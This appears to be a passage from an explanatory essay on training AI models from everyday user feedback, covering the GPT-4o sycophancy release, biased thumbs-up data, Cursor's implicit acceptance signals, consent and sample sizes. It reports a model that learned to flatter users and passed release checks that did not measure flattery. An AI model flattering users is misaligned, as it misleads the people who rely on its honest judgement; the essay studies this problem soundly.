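OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI tried the new model on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the product. The automatic tests also looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. If people reward flattery during training, asking similar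 people whether they like the result is unlikely to reveal the problem.

Users may be less able than paid labellers to notice flattery. In the business-plan example, a labeller compares two assessments of a stranger's plan. The user sees only one assessment of their own plan, has no honest one to compare it with, and wants the plan to be brilliant.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added tests for flattery to its release process and committed to blocking releases over bad behaviour even when trials with users look good.

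### Who reacts, and what they agree to

Users choose whether to rate answers, so those who do may not be typical. Suppose 90% of answers satisfy the user, 1% of satisfied users give a thumbs up, and 5% of dissatisfied users give a thumbs down. Out of 10,000 answers, the developer receives 90 likes and 50 dislikes. More than a third of the ratings are negative, although only a tenth of the answers dissatisfied their users. Changing the weights in KTO can correct the totals, but the developer still won't know what the users who gave no rating thought.

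Baidu's data was also uneven because most searches received at most one view or click, while a few received enormous numbers. Jiang and colleagues compressed the counts with a logarithm so that popular searches wouldn't dominate.

A user's failure to respond can also serve as feedback, though it is a crude signal. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of Cursor's loop that counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer doesn't accept it within ten seconds. It therefore records a rejection even if the programmer is still reading a long suggestion or has stopped to answer the phone.

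Consent is also less clear than with paid labelling. Labellers know that judging answers is their job, whereas a programmer may not realise that pressing Tab helps train a model. Baidu's data was anonymous, but removing names still leaves what people typed into the search box. The text around a code suggestion may belong to an employer who never agreed to share it. Cursor's developers are exploring versions tailored to particular organisations, which would need to keep each customer's private code out of other customers' suggestions.

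Letting users opt out changes whose preferences the model learns. If banks and hospitals opt out, the data will not include their programmers' habits. Frequent releases also make users the first people to try each new model. Cursor tests every version before release, but the version of GPT-4o that flattered users had also passed its tests.

### Who can use this source

To train a model on feedback from everyday use, a developer needs its own product, permission to use the data and a model it can retrain. A company that releases a model for download doesn't normally see how people react to it. A company that builds a product on another company's model sees the reactions but usually can't change the model freely. It can avoid this problem by building on an open model, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5.

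The number of users matters most. Suppose a team wants to know whether a new version has raised the acceptance rate from 30% to 31%. A standard statistical test needs about 33,000 suggestions from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one in ten requests to Cursor's Tab produced a suggestion, Cursor could collect all 66,000 in under three minutes. A product that makes 200 suggestions a day would need 11 months.

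A new company has no users to learn from, so it has to start with demonstrations, existing datasets, machine judges or paid labellers. Even a company with users, such as Cursor, can't learn from them about problems they don't notice. A programmer may keep code with a security hole because it runs well.
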